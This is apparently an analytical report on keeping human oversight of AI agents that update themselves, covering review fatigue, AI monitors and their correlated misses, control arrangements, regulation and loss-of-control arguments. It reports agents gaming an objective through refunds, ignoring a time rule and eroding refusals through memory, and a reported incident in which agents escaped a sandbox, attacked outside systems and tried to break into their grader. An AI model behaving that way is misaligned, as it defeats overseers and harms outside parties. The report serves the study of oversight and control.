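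An independent experiment also found weak review, though less extreme. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action let those seven actions through 40 percent of the time. What counts as overreach is partly a matter of judgment, since most people were happy with one of the seven, calling the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that call, participants still let about a third through.

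A second group saw fewer requests because an AI model had approved routine actions beforehand. The model passed all seven excessive actions to the participants, who approved 46 percent of them. A third group wrote standing rules and mostly chose to be asked each time. When asked, they approved 67 percent. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so an overseer's confidence is a poor guide to how well the oversight works.

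Field evidence also suggests that approval becomes a habit. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 11,429 reviews of AI-written pull requests by 400 people who each reviewed at least ten. Between the earliest and latest tenths of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent, while the number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 percent. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects declined over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But the agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra trust. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also found a change in how reviewers behaved, but no decline in the language of their comments.

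Human review can fail because reviewers approve requests without checking them properly or because the requests leave out important information. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and user review played a part in 105 of them. Some of those reports had more than one problem: in 80 the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative. An uninformative request to run a setup script, for example, shows a short command but not what the script will do.

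Mitchell and colleagues see a longer-term problem, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, although they must take over when it fails. A programmer who only approves an agent's code may gradually lose the skill needed to judge it. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that if developers use people's responses for training, careless approvals would teach the system that its mistakes were acceptable.

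### Why self-updates are harder to review

Most of this evidence concerns single actions or changes to ordinary software. Self-updates are probably harder to judge, mainly because their effects come later. Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily found faults that caused a visible failure, but they often missed faults in code that passed the available checks, while feeling highly confident and sometimes after running only generic checks. A reviewer usually sees a self-update before any fault in it has caused a visible failure. For example, the billing agent's note about generated files looks fine when the agent writes it, but if it is wrong about some other folder, nothing fails until a task involves that folder.

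A reviewer can compare a command with the current task, but a note or tool may also affect many later tasks, including some that nobody has thought of yet. A reviewer would have been right to approve the tool that removed names from customer records. The reviewer could have foreseen its failure on medical records only by asking where else the agent might use it, which takes more than ten minutes. Even when the effects appear, each task may change so little that the shift is visible only against a fixed baseline.

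Finally, an update depends on earlier ones. Suppose one note tells the billing agent to run the test script before every delivery, and a later update makes the script skip slow tests. Either is reasonable alone, but together they let untested code through with a record of having passed. A reviewer who sees only the second change has to know about the first. Among 500 updates there are

500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750

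pairs that could interact in this way. Most pairs have nothing to do with each other, but somebody has to know which ones do. Supervision has the same difficulty. If updates arrive evenly around the clock, a supervisor who looks in every 45 minutes finds about sixteen new ones, and the later ones may already build on the earlier ones.

An agent's self-updates, such as notes or new tools, can usually wait until the evening for review, whereas a command often has to run immediately for the job to continue. The delay gives reviewers time to test an update on a range of tasks and to review related updates together. Waiting is less practical when the agent needs the update to finish its current job, and tests won't reveal problems that appear only in tasks they don't cover.

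### AI reviewers

Since people are too slow, the obvious remedy is to have AI do most of the reviewing. In the same experiment in which testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, Anthropic's AI reviewer blocked 89 percent, and its performance did not decline during long sessions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports how an earlier version performed on actions that agents had really attempted. It missed 17 percent of 52 overeager actions, which went further than the user had authorised, and wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 actions from ordinary use. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent.

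The table applies these rates to the company with 500 updates a day to show how such a reviewer could affect review capacity. It assumes that people read whatever the AI flags. The last column uses the 13.6 percent recognition rate from the testers.

| Method, over 30 days | Human reading time (hours) | Harmful updates that a person sees, out of 15 | Harmful updates that a person recognises |
|---|---|---|---|
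| People review everything | 2,500 | 15 | 2.0 |
| People check a random 5 percent | 125 | 0.75 | 0.1 |
| People check what the AI flags | 12 | 12.5 | 1.7 |

The AI reviewer greatly reduces the reading, to about 72 cases a month, of which 12 or 13 are harmful. But if people judge the flagged cases as poorly as the testers did, they will approve most of them. Yan's second group approved almost half of the excessive actions that the AI had passed on to it. So a flag should come with the reason for it, or the AI's objection should block the update unless a person gives reasons to overrule it. People with two or three cases a day also have time to investigate each one, which the testers did not have.

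OpenAI already uses a system of this kind for its internal coding agents. AI News reports that an AI monitor examined tens of millions of agent runs in about five months and passed roughly 1,000 conversations to people. If people had spent ten minutes reviewing each run, even ten million runs would have required about 1,900 full-time reviewers for the whole period. According to LLMBase, the monitor reads each run within 30 minutes of its end and flagged every interaction that employees had independently reported. Because this audit happens after the run, it may come soon enough to limit damage but not to prevent it. The comparison with employee reports also doesn't count problems that both the employees and the monitor missed.

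The main objection is that an AI reviewer may share the agent's mistakes. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), which puts this forward as a hypothesis, argues that two models from the same family have similar training and therefore similar blind spots. If two reviewers miss shares a and b of the harmful updates, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

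If two independent reviewers each miss 20 percent of faults, together they miss only 4 percent. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they miss 12 percent, and at a correlation of 1 the second reviewer adds nothing. The agent that wrote the update is in effect the first reviewer, because it would not have proposed the change if it had noticed the fault. A reviewer that shares the agent's blind spots will therefore be worse at catching the agent's own mistakes than at catching errors that researchers have planted.

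Different models do make similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated among models from the same developer and among more accurate models, so the overlap may grow as models improve. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models. On one set of benchmarks, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. With three wrong answers to choose from, chance alone would give 33 percent.

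Reviewers' findings overlap only partly, though. *When Does a Second Model Help?* also compared the problems that reviewers reported. Two reviews by the same model shared 52 percent of their findings, while reviews by different models shared 37 to 46 percent. A second review is therefore useful even from the same model, and somewhat more useful from another. The review should at least be separate from the work it checks, because the models in *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) often failed to correct errors in their own output that they corrected when the same errors came from outside.

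Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. The best system found 71 and the worst 30, but together they found 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. If AI reviewers also miss omissions in self-updates, that is a serious weakness, because several cases of misevolution involved something missing, such as a check that a tool should have made. Litvak did not count false alarms, which would have added work for anyone reading the combined reports.

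Reviewers can notice omissions more easily if they know what should be there. *The Specification as Quality Gate* argues that without a written specification, a code reviewer can only compare the code with itself. For a self-update, the specification could state which tasks the change is for, what it may alter and which checks must remain. The reviewer's instructions also affect how many errors it finds. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two older models on 145 planted errors, and adding one sentence telling them to verify the content roughly doubled the small share they found.

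Anthropic states that its AI reviewer does not replace careful human review where the stakes are high. AI reviewers clearly do better than tired people clicking through requests, but the published figures don't include a comparison with a rested specialist who has an hour for one update. Such hour-long reviews remain practical only for a handful of updates a day.

People also have to find out how much the AI reviewer misses. At the rates above, it lets through two or three harmful updates a month, and a random 5 percent check of the updates it passed has only a 12 percent chance of including any of them. A company can get an answer sooner by planting known bad updates in the queue and keeping them from taking effect. With 100 planted updates, the company can measure a miss rate of 17 percent to within about 7 points, but only for the kinds of fault it thought to plant.

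## Which decisions people can keep

Reviewers can study only a handful of updates closely each day, so a company has to choose which learning decisions they review. Liu and van der Schaar argue that neither the agent nor people should make all of these decisions. An agent in full control of its learning can get stuck in unproductive loops or drift away from what people want, while people who make every decision become a bottleneck. Their paper describes three ways of dividing control, in about a sentence each, and reports no tests of them.

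### Three ways to share control

Under shared responsibility, people and the agent oversee the learning together, and each does what it is better at. The agent might pick its own exercises while an engineer judges whether a month of practice has made it more useful. The engineers need to know what the agent is good at and to check again whenever the underlying model changes. The arrangement also needs their constant attention, which is probably why it fails. People who approve routine requests all day stop reading them, and when two parties share a decision, each may assume the other has checked it.

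People can instead set the goals and limits and let the agent manage its learning within them, which Liu and van der Schaar call hierarchical guidance. This takes less time, but people have to do most of the thinking before the agent starts. They need an objective that still makes sense once the agent has found the easiest way to score well on it. Customer satisfaction no longer seemed a reasonable objective once an agent learned that refunds raise it. People also have to enforce the limits. One research agent settled on a method after five hours, despite a written rule requiring 48 hours of exploration.

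Gradual handoff starts with people in charge and gives the agent more decisions as it becomes more capable, trustworthy and transparent. Each step needs evidence, which can be expensive to collect. Suppose a company will let an agent adopt its own notes once it is 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 are harmful. If exactly 1 in 1,000 were harmful, the chance that reviewers would find nothing wrong in n notes is

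0.999ⁿ

This falls below 5 percent only after about 3,000 notes. Reviewing them at ten minutes each takes 500 hours. If reviewers recognise only half of the harmful notes, they need to review about 6,000 without finding a harmful one.

The agent also keeps changing during the trial, so much of the record describes earlier versions. And a company may find it hard to resume making a decision if its staff are out of practice. Yang proposes making the handover easier to reverse than to extend. A reduction in the agent's authority can take effect immediately, and the agent may reduce its own autonomy when uncertain, but any increase beyond the owner's limit needs approval from outside the model.

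A company can combine these arrangements by first setting goals and limits, then handing the agent control of low-risk updates, one kind at a time. Hierarchical guidance is the best starting point because setting goals and limits takes little extra work as the number of updates grows.

### What each decision costs

How much a human decision slows the agent down depends mostly on how often it comes up. If one learning cycle takes the agent c hours of work, and it has to wait w hours at each of n gates, the cycle takes

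T = c + nw

If each cycle needs two hours of work and a four-hour approval, it takes six hours, so the agent learns at a third of its former speed. If people approve only once every fifty cycles, 100 hours of work take 104 hours. The actual slowdown may be smaller if the agent has other work to do while it waits.

People can keep control of the objective with almost no loss of speed, because it rarely changes, and it determines the purpose of all the agent's practice. They still have to compare the agent's results with the original request now and then, because an agent can replace its objective without asking. Yang would let an agent adopt a smaller goal of its own if the goal stays within the agent's mission, adds no permissions, has a measurable result and a time or budget limit, and is reversible. The owner would have to approve any change to the mission, the privacy policy or the intended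 users.

People gain much less from choosing the practice tasks. There may be hundreds of them, and in Minecraft a language model chose better tasks than those on a list written by people. Controlling where the agent practises is more useful. Liu and van der Schaar want agents to learn by trial and error only in sandboxes, closed environments that contain the effects of mistakes, until developers have reliable monitoring and ways to intervene. An agent may learn more slowly in a sandbox if the simulated customers are a poor substitute for real ones.

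An agent's learning method affects how easily people can read and undo what it has learned. Approving the method each time would be slow, but people can decide once which methods are available. Yang rates changes to memory as low to moderate risk, skills as moderate, prompts and routing as moderate to high, weights as high, and the improvement procedure itself as highest. These ratings are his judgment, and they may understate the risk from memory, since SE-Agent refused far fewer requests for malicious code once it had accumulated memories. A company that lets an agent keep notes but forbids weight updates still has to test the agent's behaviour.

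Keeping the evaluator gives people a lot of control with little delay, because a program can apply their tests to thousands of updates. Writing good tests takes days or weeks, though, and people have to do it again whenever the agent outgrows the old ones. If the agent controls the evaluator, it can make a harmful update look like progress, which makes people's control over the objective and over which updates are accepted much less useful.

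By controlling acceptance, people can stop a harmful update even if every earlier decision went wrong. But this can be the most expensive decision to keep, since 500 updates a day would need about eleven full-time reviewers. A commentary in the National Law Review suggests that firms could require documented human approval before a model modifies itself or builds its successor. This is affordable for a new model but not for every note in a memory file, so a fixed rule has to accept the routine updates. Yang's rule for replacing an agent A with a new version A′ includes three conditions:

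Perf(A′) − Perf(A) ≥ τₚ

Safe(A′) ≥ τₛ

Risk(A′) − Risk(A) ≤ τᵣ

Perf is the score on tasks kept out of training, Safe is a safety score, and the agent does not control the thresholds τ. The new version must also stay within approved permissions, have a complete record of where it came from and allow a return to the old version. The risk condition compares each version only with the one before, so it could miss a slow drift, but the safety condition sets a fixed minimum. If that minimum is a 90 percent refusal rate, an agent that starts at 99 percent can lose at most nine points, however many updates it makes.

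People can also easily keep the decision about when to stop. A limit on time, money or the number of updates causes no delay until the agent reaches it, and it restricts how much can change before someone checks again. People can still let the agent stop earlier, which may waste an opportunity but rarely does damage.

### Enforcement

People keep these decisions only if the agent cannot override them. In Yang's design, the evaluator, permissions, logs and shutdown mechanism run under a separate administrative identity, and for high-risk systems on a separate machine or behind another security boundary. The agent can request authorisation, but if the policy is missing or the evaluator is uncertain, the system denies it. Yang would also divide the tests into a public set for debugging, a private set for deciding on updates, a hidden final set, and a changing set based on real failures.

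His full design is only a proposal, but a fixed evaluator outside the agent's control is already common in experiments. The main experiments with the Darwin system and hyperagents used one, which shows that the arrangement is workable. These experiments don't measure how much harm it prevents, because they include no comparison with agents that could edit their own tests.

The evidence for keeping old versions is better, at least for improving performance. The Darwin system produced a much better agent when it could return to older versions in its archive. The benefit for safety is less certain. Deleting an agent's harmful skills may not remove errors that later skills have inherited, so a company needs a record of which updates built on which. The company also can't undo everything the agent has already done. For example, a shop that deletes the note that led to a bad refund may never get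 the money back.

Limits on permissions work regardless of what the agent has learned. If the payment system rejects refunds above $50, no note in the agent's memory can change that. When developers combine two agents into a new one, Yang would give it only permissions that both parents had and the owner approves. Developers already use such limits in experiments, but containment can fail. The National Law Review commentary describes how agents escaped from a leading developer's sandbox and attacked outside systems. The developer did not detect this until one of the targets began to track the attack.

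Re-testing after a set amount of change limits how long a fault can go unnoticed. If a full test follows every k updates, and a harmful update is equally likely at any point, it stays in use for about k/2 updates on average before the next test. With 500 updates a day and a test after every 1,000, that is about one day. Researchers have found both gradual and sudden declines in safety by testing at regular intervals, so the method can work. But the number of updates is a crude measure of change, because one new rule can alter behaviour more than a hundred new facts. A company could also repeat the test when the agent's actions on a fixed set of tasks have changed by more than a chosen amount.

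Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, which would let an outside body check how independently an agent operates. A developer would submit a working agent and an autonomy case, which is evidence that the agent behaves at one of their five autonomy levels and no higher. The certifier could be a government agency, a non-profit such as METR, or a company. It would run private tests and, if the agent passed, issue a certificate that other developers and agents could read in the agent's metadata.

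Such a certificate would help a buyer find out how often an agent consults its user, but it would not prove that the agent is safe. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that earns money on its own poses a risk similar to that of an agent that needs only a simple approval. The certificates would also work poorly for agents like the billing agent, whose self-updates would keep triggering renewals. A certifier could avoid this by approving the procedure for making changes instead of each version.

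### Changes approved in advance

Regulators of medical devices already do something similar. In the United States, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when it applies to sell a device that uses AI. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan contain three parts:

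1. The changes the manufacturer intends to make.
2. The method for developing, validating and implementing them.
3. An assessment of their impact.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without another marketing submission for each one. According to Mondaq's *FDA's Final Guidance Provides Practical Approach for AI-Enabled Devices Implementing Post-Market Modifications*, the method must cover data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures for every change. That article discusses the first final version of the guidance, from December 2024, but the National Law Review reports that the current version dates from 18 August 2025.

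Suppose a program looks for tumours on scans, and its manufacturer expects to retrain it as hospitals buy new scanners. The plan could specify where the new images come from, what score the retrained program must reach on a fixed test, and how hospitals can return to the old version. Retraining under those conditions would not need another submission. The plan would not cover changing the program to look for a different disease. This approach suits manufacturers that can describe their changes beforehand, which is harder when an agent invents the changes.

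The European Union's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit assessment, and some AI in products already covered by safety law, such as medical devices. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires measures against feedback loops in systems that continue to learn. In these loops, biased outputs influence later inputs, as could happen in a loan system that learns from its own past decisions.

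After any "substantial modification", Article 43(4) requires a high-risk system to undergo a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, explains that a substantial modification is a change that was not foreseen in the initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

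The European Commission's *Article 43* makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes "pre-determined by the provider" by the time of the first assessment "shall not constitute a substantial modification" if the technical documentation includes them. The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes this kind of learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out" and adds that the provider must also have assessed the changes in advance.

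Much depends on who checks the plan. The FDA reviews it in the American system, but under Article 43 most providers of Annex III systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves. CERRE notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment. They still have to keep changes within the limits of their risk assessment, but a provider that allowed any memory update that raised customer satisfaction would have set almost no limit.

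Even a careful plan can overlook effects on other systems. CERRE gives the hypothetical example of a hospital where one AI system estimates the risk of surgery. A second uses that estimate to suggest an anaesthetic dose, and a third uses it to set ward alarm thresholds. A planned update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients. But it also slightly changes what the scores mean, so the other two systems may receive inputs outside the range their makers validated them for. The alarms could become less reliable even though nobody has changed the alarm system.

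These obligations for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed their dates of application. According to the regulation, delays to technical standards and national arrangements made compliance harder than expected.

| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
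|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under existing safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendments, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also allow the European Commission to limit the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 for some regulated products, including those on human oversight and feedback loops. It can do this only where other EU law protects people at least as well, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify the details. The amendments also replace paragraph 3 of Article 43, but the Commission's page for the article still shows the old text.

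### A plan for a customer-service agent

The same approach can work for an agent that learns from its own memory. Suppose an online shop has an agent that answers questions, arranges exchanges and pays refunds of up to $50. After each conversation, it can write a note for later use. Such an agent would not normally count as high-risk, so the shop would adopt a change plan voluntarily. (Transparency duties for AI that deals directly with people are not part of the postponement, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator.)

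| Kind of change | Examples | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Product facts, delivery times, clearer wording | A program checks facts against the shop's records and accepts the note |
| Tested first | A new routine for damaged parcels, a different way of retrieving notes | The agent can use the change after it passes a fixed test |
| Needs a person | Refund rules, advice on customers' rights, new tools, changes to standing instructions or weights | A named manager approves or rejects it |
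| Blocked | Changes to the tests, refund limit, logs or change plan | The agent has no write access |

A program outside the agent's control sorts the notes and sends anything it can't classify to the manager. If the agent writes 500 notes a day and five need the manager, reviewing those five takes about 50 minutes, compared with 83 hours for all 500. The program will make mistakes, though, so the shop also has to test what the agent does. For example, the note "Customers with late parcels are happiest with a quick settlement" looks like advice about tone, but the agent may treat it as a reason to pay refunds.

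The shop tests for this with 400 simulated requests in which a refund would break its policy. It runs them after every 200 new notes, and at least once a week. Suppose the first approved version wrongly pays a refund in about eight cases, or 2 percent. If a later version does so in 20 or more, the shop goes back to the last version that passed. If the true rate were still 2 percent, this would happen by chance in fewer than one test in a thousand. If the rate had risen to 6 percent, the test would detect the change about five times in six, and at 10 percent almost every time. Because the threshold stays the same from version to version, the test also detects slow drift. Customer satisfaction does not affect the result.

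The shop can limit losses between tests with a daily ceiling on refunds. With a ceiling of $2,000, an agent that went wrong right after a weekly test could pay out at most $14,000 before the next one. The plan should also identify other systems that depend on the agent's behaviour. For example, a fraud detector adjusted to the agent's earlier refund pattern might start flagging honest customers after a harmless update to the agent.

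A change in the agent's purpose may be the hardest to handle. Suppose the agent learns to offer payment in instalments and begins to judge which customers are likely to pay. This comes close to credit assessment, a high-risk use, although nobody at the shop decided to use the agent that way. CERRE considers the Act's rule on changes of purpose poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour. The shop can prevent this change by denying the agent access to payment histories and the instalment system until a person approves the new use.

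## Whether functional autonomy leads to loss of control

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large international group of experts, uses "loss of control" to mean AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. A badly behaved customer-service agent does not meet this definition if the shop using it can switch it off and restore an earlier version. The report, published in February 2026, judged that the systems of the time were not capable enough to cause loss of control, and found that experts disagreed about how likely it is in the future.

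The argument that functional autonomy leads to loss of control has five premises:

1. Agents make more and more of their own learning decisions.
2. These decisions change how the agents behave, sometimes for the worse.
3. People cannot check the changes as fast as agents make them.
4. Competition discourages companies from slowing down.
5. Some of the resulting behaviour could do severe damage that is hard to reverse.

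If all five premises are true, people will sooner or later fail to stop an agent whose self-updates have made it dangerous. But moderate doubts about each premise add up. Someone who is 90 percent sure of each, given those before it, should be only 59 percent sure of all five (0.9⁵). At 70 percent each, the figure is 17 percent. People could also lose control in other ways, so a low figure for this argument doesn't mean AI is safe.

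### Autonomy as a choice

The first premise describes recent years fairly well. Agents already choose practice tasks and edit their own code, and by Anthropic's count Claude leads about a quarter of the company's AI research and development. But Feng and colleagues regard autonomy as a design decision, so a developer can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every action. They think their lowest level of autonomy, at which the agent helps only on request, is well suited to expert work where mistakes have serious consequences. By the same reasoning, a company could let an agent write routine notes but only suggest changes to its evaluator.

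The premise is a prediction about what companies will choose, and their choices differ. Mint quotes Elon Musk as saying in March 2026 that "humans are gradually getting less and less in the loop" when xAI improves its Grok models. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, says his company wants systems that work within limits and do not have a high degree of autonomy.

Greater capability still makes it more tempting to remove human approval, because a faster agent spends a larger share of its time waiting. In the earlier example, an agent worked for two hours and then waited four hours for approval, so removing the approval would have made it learn three times as fast. If a better model does the same work in 15 minutes and the wait is still four hours, removing the approval makes it learn 17 times as fast.

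Companies could also rule out full autonomy. Feng and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Margaret Mitchell and others argue against developing fully autonomous agents. Such a rule would exclude an agent that controls all six learning decisions, but it might not stop an agent from taking over five of them one at a time, since no single step amounts to full autonomy. A workable ban would probably have to name the decisions that agents may never make, such as the choice of their own evaluator.

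### Agents without motives

Experiments directly support the second premise, since self-training, stored memories and new workflows have all made agents refuse fewer harmful requests. It is less clear whether such faults could grow into something people cannot stop. Franceschelli and Musolesi hold that current agents lack both liberty, meaning independence from controlling principles, and the capacity for intentional action. If they are right, an agent has nothing of its own to gain from escaping control.

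Franceschelli and Musolesi warn that real intrinsic motivation could allow agents to escape human control. They also warn that an agent that set its own goals and wrote its own reward functions might drift so far from what people want that it would no longer be useful. Their account suggests that the worst dangers lie with a kind of agent that doesn't exist yet, though they do not conclude that agents are safe.

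But an agent without a motive can still do harm if it is good at reaching a target that differs from what people wanted. For example, the agent that learned to grant refunds had no interest in refunds themselves. A much more serious case occurred at OpenAI in July 2026, in a test environment with more than 1,200 agents. According to National Law Review, agents left the environment, coordinated with one another and attacked outside systems to pass a test they would otherwise probably have failed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, adds that the systems they attacked had nothing to do with the task and that the agents also tried to break into the system that graded them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, acknowledges similar but less severe incidents at his own company.

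These incidents are evidence about autonomous action rather than self-improvement. The agents exceeded their authorised scope to finish a task, and the accounts do not attribute this to changes the agents had made to their own weights or scaffold. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* leaves open whether the incidents show an uncontrollable technology or industry-wide negligence. The difference matters because a company can repair a badly secured test environment, but a tendency to get around obstacles would reappear in the next one. Poor security and this tendency probably both contributed, since the agents would still have attempted the attack under better containment, though it might have failed.

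The lack of motives is also less reassuring for agents that update themselves, because a saved note or adapter can carry a mistaken aim from one job to the next. An agent that kept nothing between sessions would have to arrive at a harmful plan again in each one.

### Limits on the pace of self-improvement

A company with 500 self-updates a day would need about eleven full-time reviewers to read them all. The third premise would matter much less if self-improvement soon stalled. There is some reason to expect this, because an agent without a good evaluator can't tell whether a change is an improvement, and several methods have stopped improving after a few rounds.

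A poor evaluator limits how good an agent becomes, but not how many changes the agent makes. It may keep updating itself and accept more useless or harmful changes, so its abilities could stall while oversight gets harder. Some of the most important work does have good evaluators, since a program can easily measure how fast code runs or how accurately a model predicts text.

Even with good evaluators, progress need not accelerate for long. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when AI's help with AI research would make progress speed up by itself, with no growth in the number of researchers or in computing power. Their model centres on algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computation to train a model to a given level. (The training time needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, has fallen by a factor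 of about 700.) Progress accelerates by itself if

e₁ + e₂e₃ > 1

Each e is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. The direct effect of existing efficiency on the rate of new improvements is e₁, the effect of AI capability on that rate is e₂, and the effect of efficiency on capability is e₃. The product e₂e₃ represents the loop in which better algorithms lead to better AI, which finds better algorithms. In industries from farming to semiconductors, e₁ is well below 1 because ideas get harder to find, so the loop would have to make up the difference.

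Cunningham and colleagues measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculated that feedback would be self-sustaining only if each additional point made AI research and development at least 15 percent more productive. Using reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, they roughly estimate that the gain per point has been about 9 percent since the launch of coding agents. This suggests that feedback was not yet self-sustaining in September 2026, although they believe it is getting stronger and stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain.

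A loop can fall short of this threshold and still have a large effect. At 9 percent, it has roughly 0.6 of the strength it needs. Suppose a company hires researchers who would raise efficiency by 1 percent without any further help from better AI. The better AI that results adds another 0.6 percent, which leads to a further 0.36 percent, and so on. If the strength of the loop stays the same, the total approaches

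1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5

percent. At a strength of 0.8 it would approach 5 percent, and only at 1 would it grow without limit. Research could thus outpace a company's reviewers long before it became self-sustaining.

The loop may also weaken as AI uses up the easy improvements. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more where results are cheap to check, such as making a finished model run faster, than where checking is expensive, such as designing a new type of model. Suppose the overall efficiency A depends on two processes whose costs add up:

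1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If A₁ and A₂ both start at 1, A is 0.5. Making the second process ten times as efficient raises A to 0.91, but even a perfect second process could only double it to 1. After that gain, progress stalls until AI can also improve the first process. Shortages of computing power, data or good human judgment could also limit progress.

### Evidence from inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR studied internal data and interviewed staff from August to October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) puts the speedup on Anthropic's own index at a factor of 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent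 of the acceleration to AI. That is roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

The estimate is fragile. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. The index also favours tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. Employees guessed in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

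A doubled pace is compatible with the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues, since a loop can speed up research considerably without being self-sustaining. It also doesn't show that agents now make the learning decisions. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists them and that its fully autonomous contributions play a smaller part. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR found that AI cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to training. But if a year's progress now takes six months, testers have half as long to examine it, whether people or agents made the decisions.

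Observers disagree about what comes next. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI) less than a year away. He concedes that someone looking only at publicly released models could argue that the pace has hardly changed, apart from one jump. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Mint in September that models have helped build their successors for years, and that experiments in which models train new models have produced minor improvements but no big creative leaps. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next twelve months but had little confidence in that conclusion. One year of partly secret data is too little to predict when full self-improvement will arrive, but it is a good reason not to plan on a slowdown.

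### Competition and the calls for a slower pace

In September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to increase model capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. The growing role of AI in building AI and the incident at OpenAI had persuaded him. His plan has three steps. First, each company would give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace, with help from governments where the law makes coordination difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

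Amodei calls this "pacing" and distinguishes it from a halt to training. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

Some companies have slowed down, which counts against the fourth premise. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to admit evaluators on the same terms as Anthropic. By late November, both companies had taken steps to slow the development of advanced models, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. Anthropic postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to at least January. It will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier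 model to help build its successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the postponement let the company move staff to security work, where they found and fixed over 18,000 issues. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay.

Yet the details also show the effect of competition. Amodei himself recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times sees the much shorter 14-day wait as a sign of pressure from investors and the race between companies. If AI had cut the time between model generations from twelve months to six, and each day of waiting delayed the next generation by a day, a 14-day wait would cancel about 8 percent of the time saved, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would cancel a third to a half. The real effect would be smaller because people and older models can keep working during the wait. Anthropic also released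 two new frontier models in November.

Critics want stronger measures. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI objects that Amodei's proposals would not stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that Anthropic has lobbied for only one federal bill, which would have limited the government's power to block dangerous models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed permanently banning AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pausing advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist.

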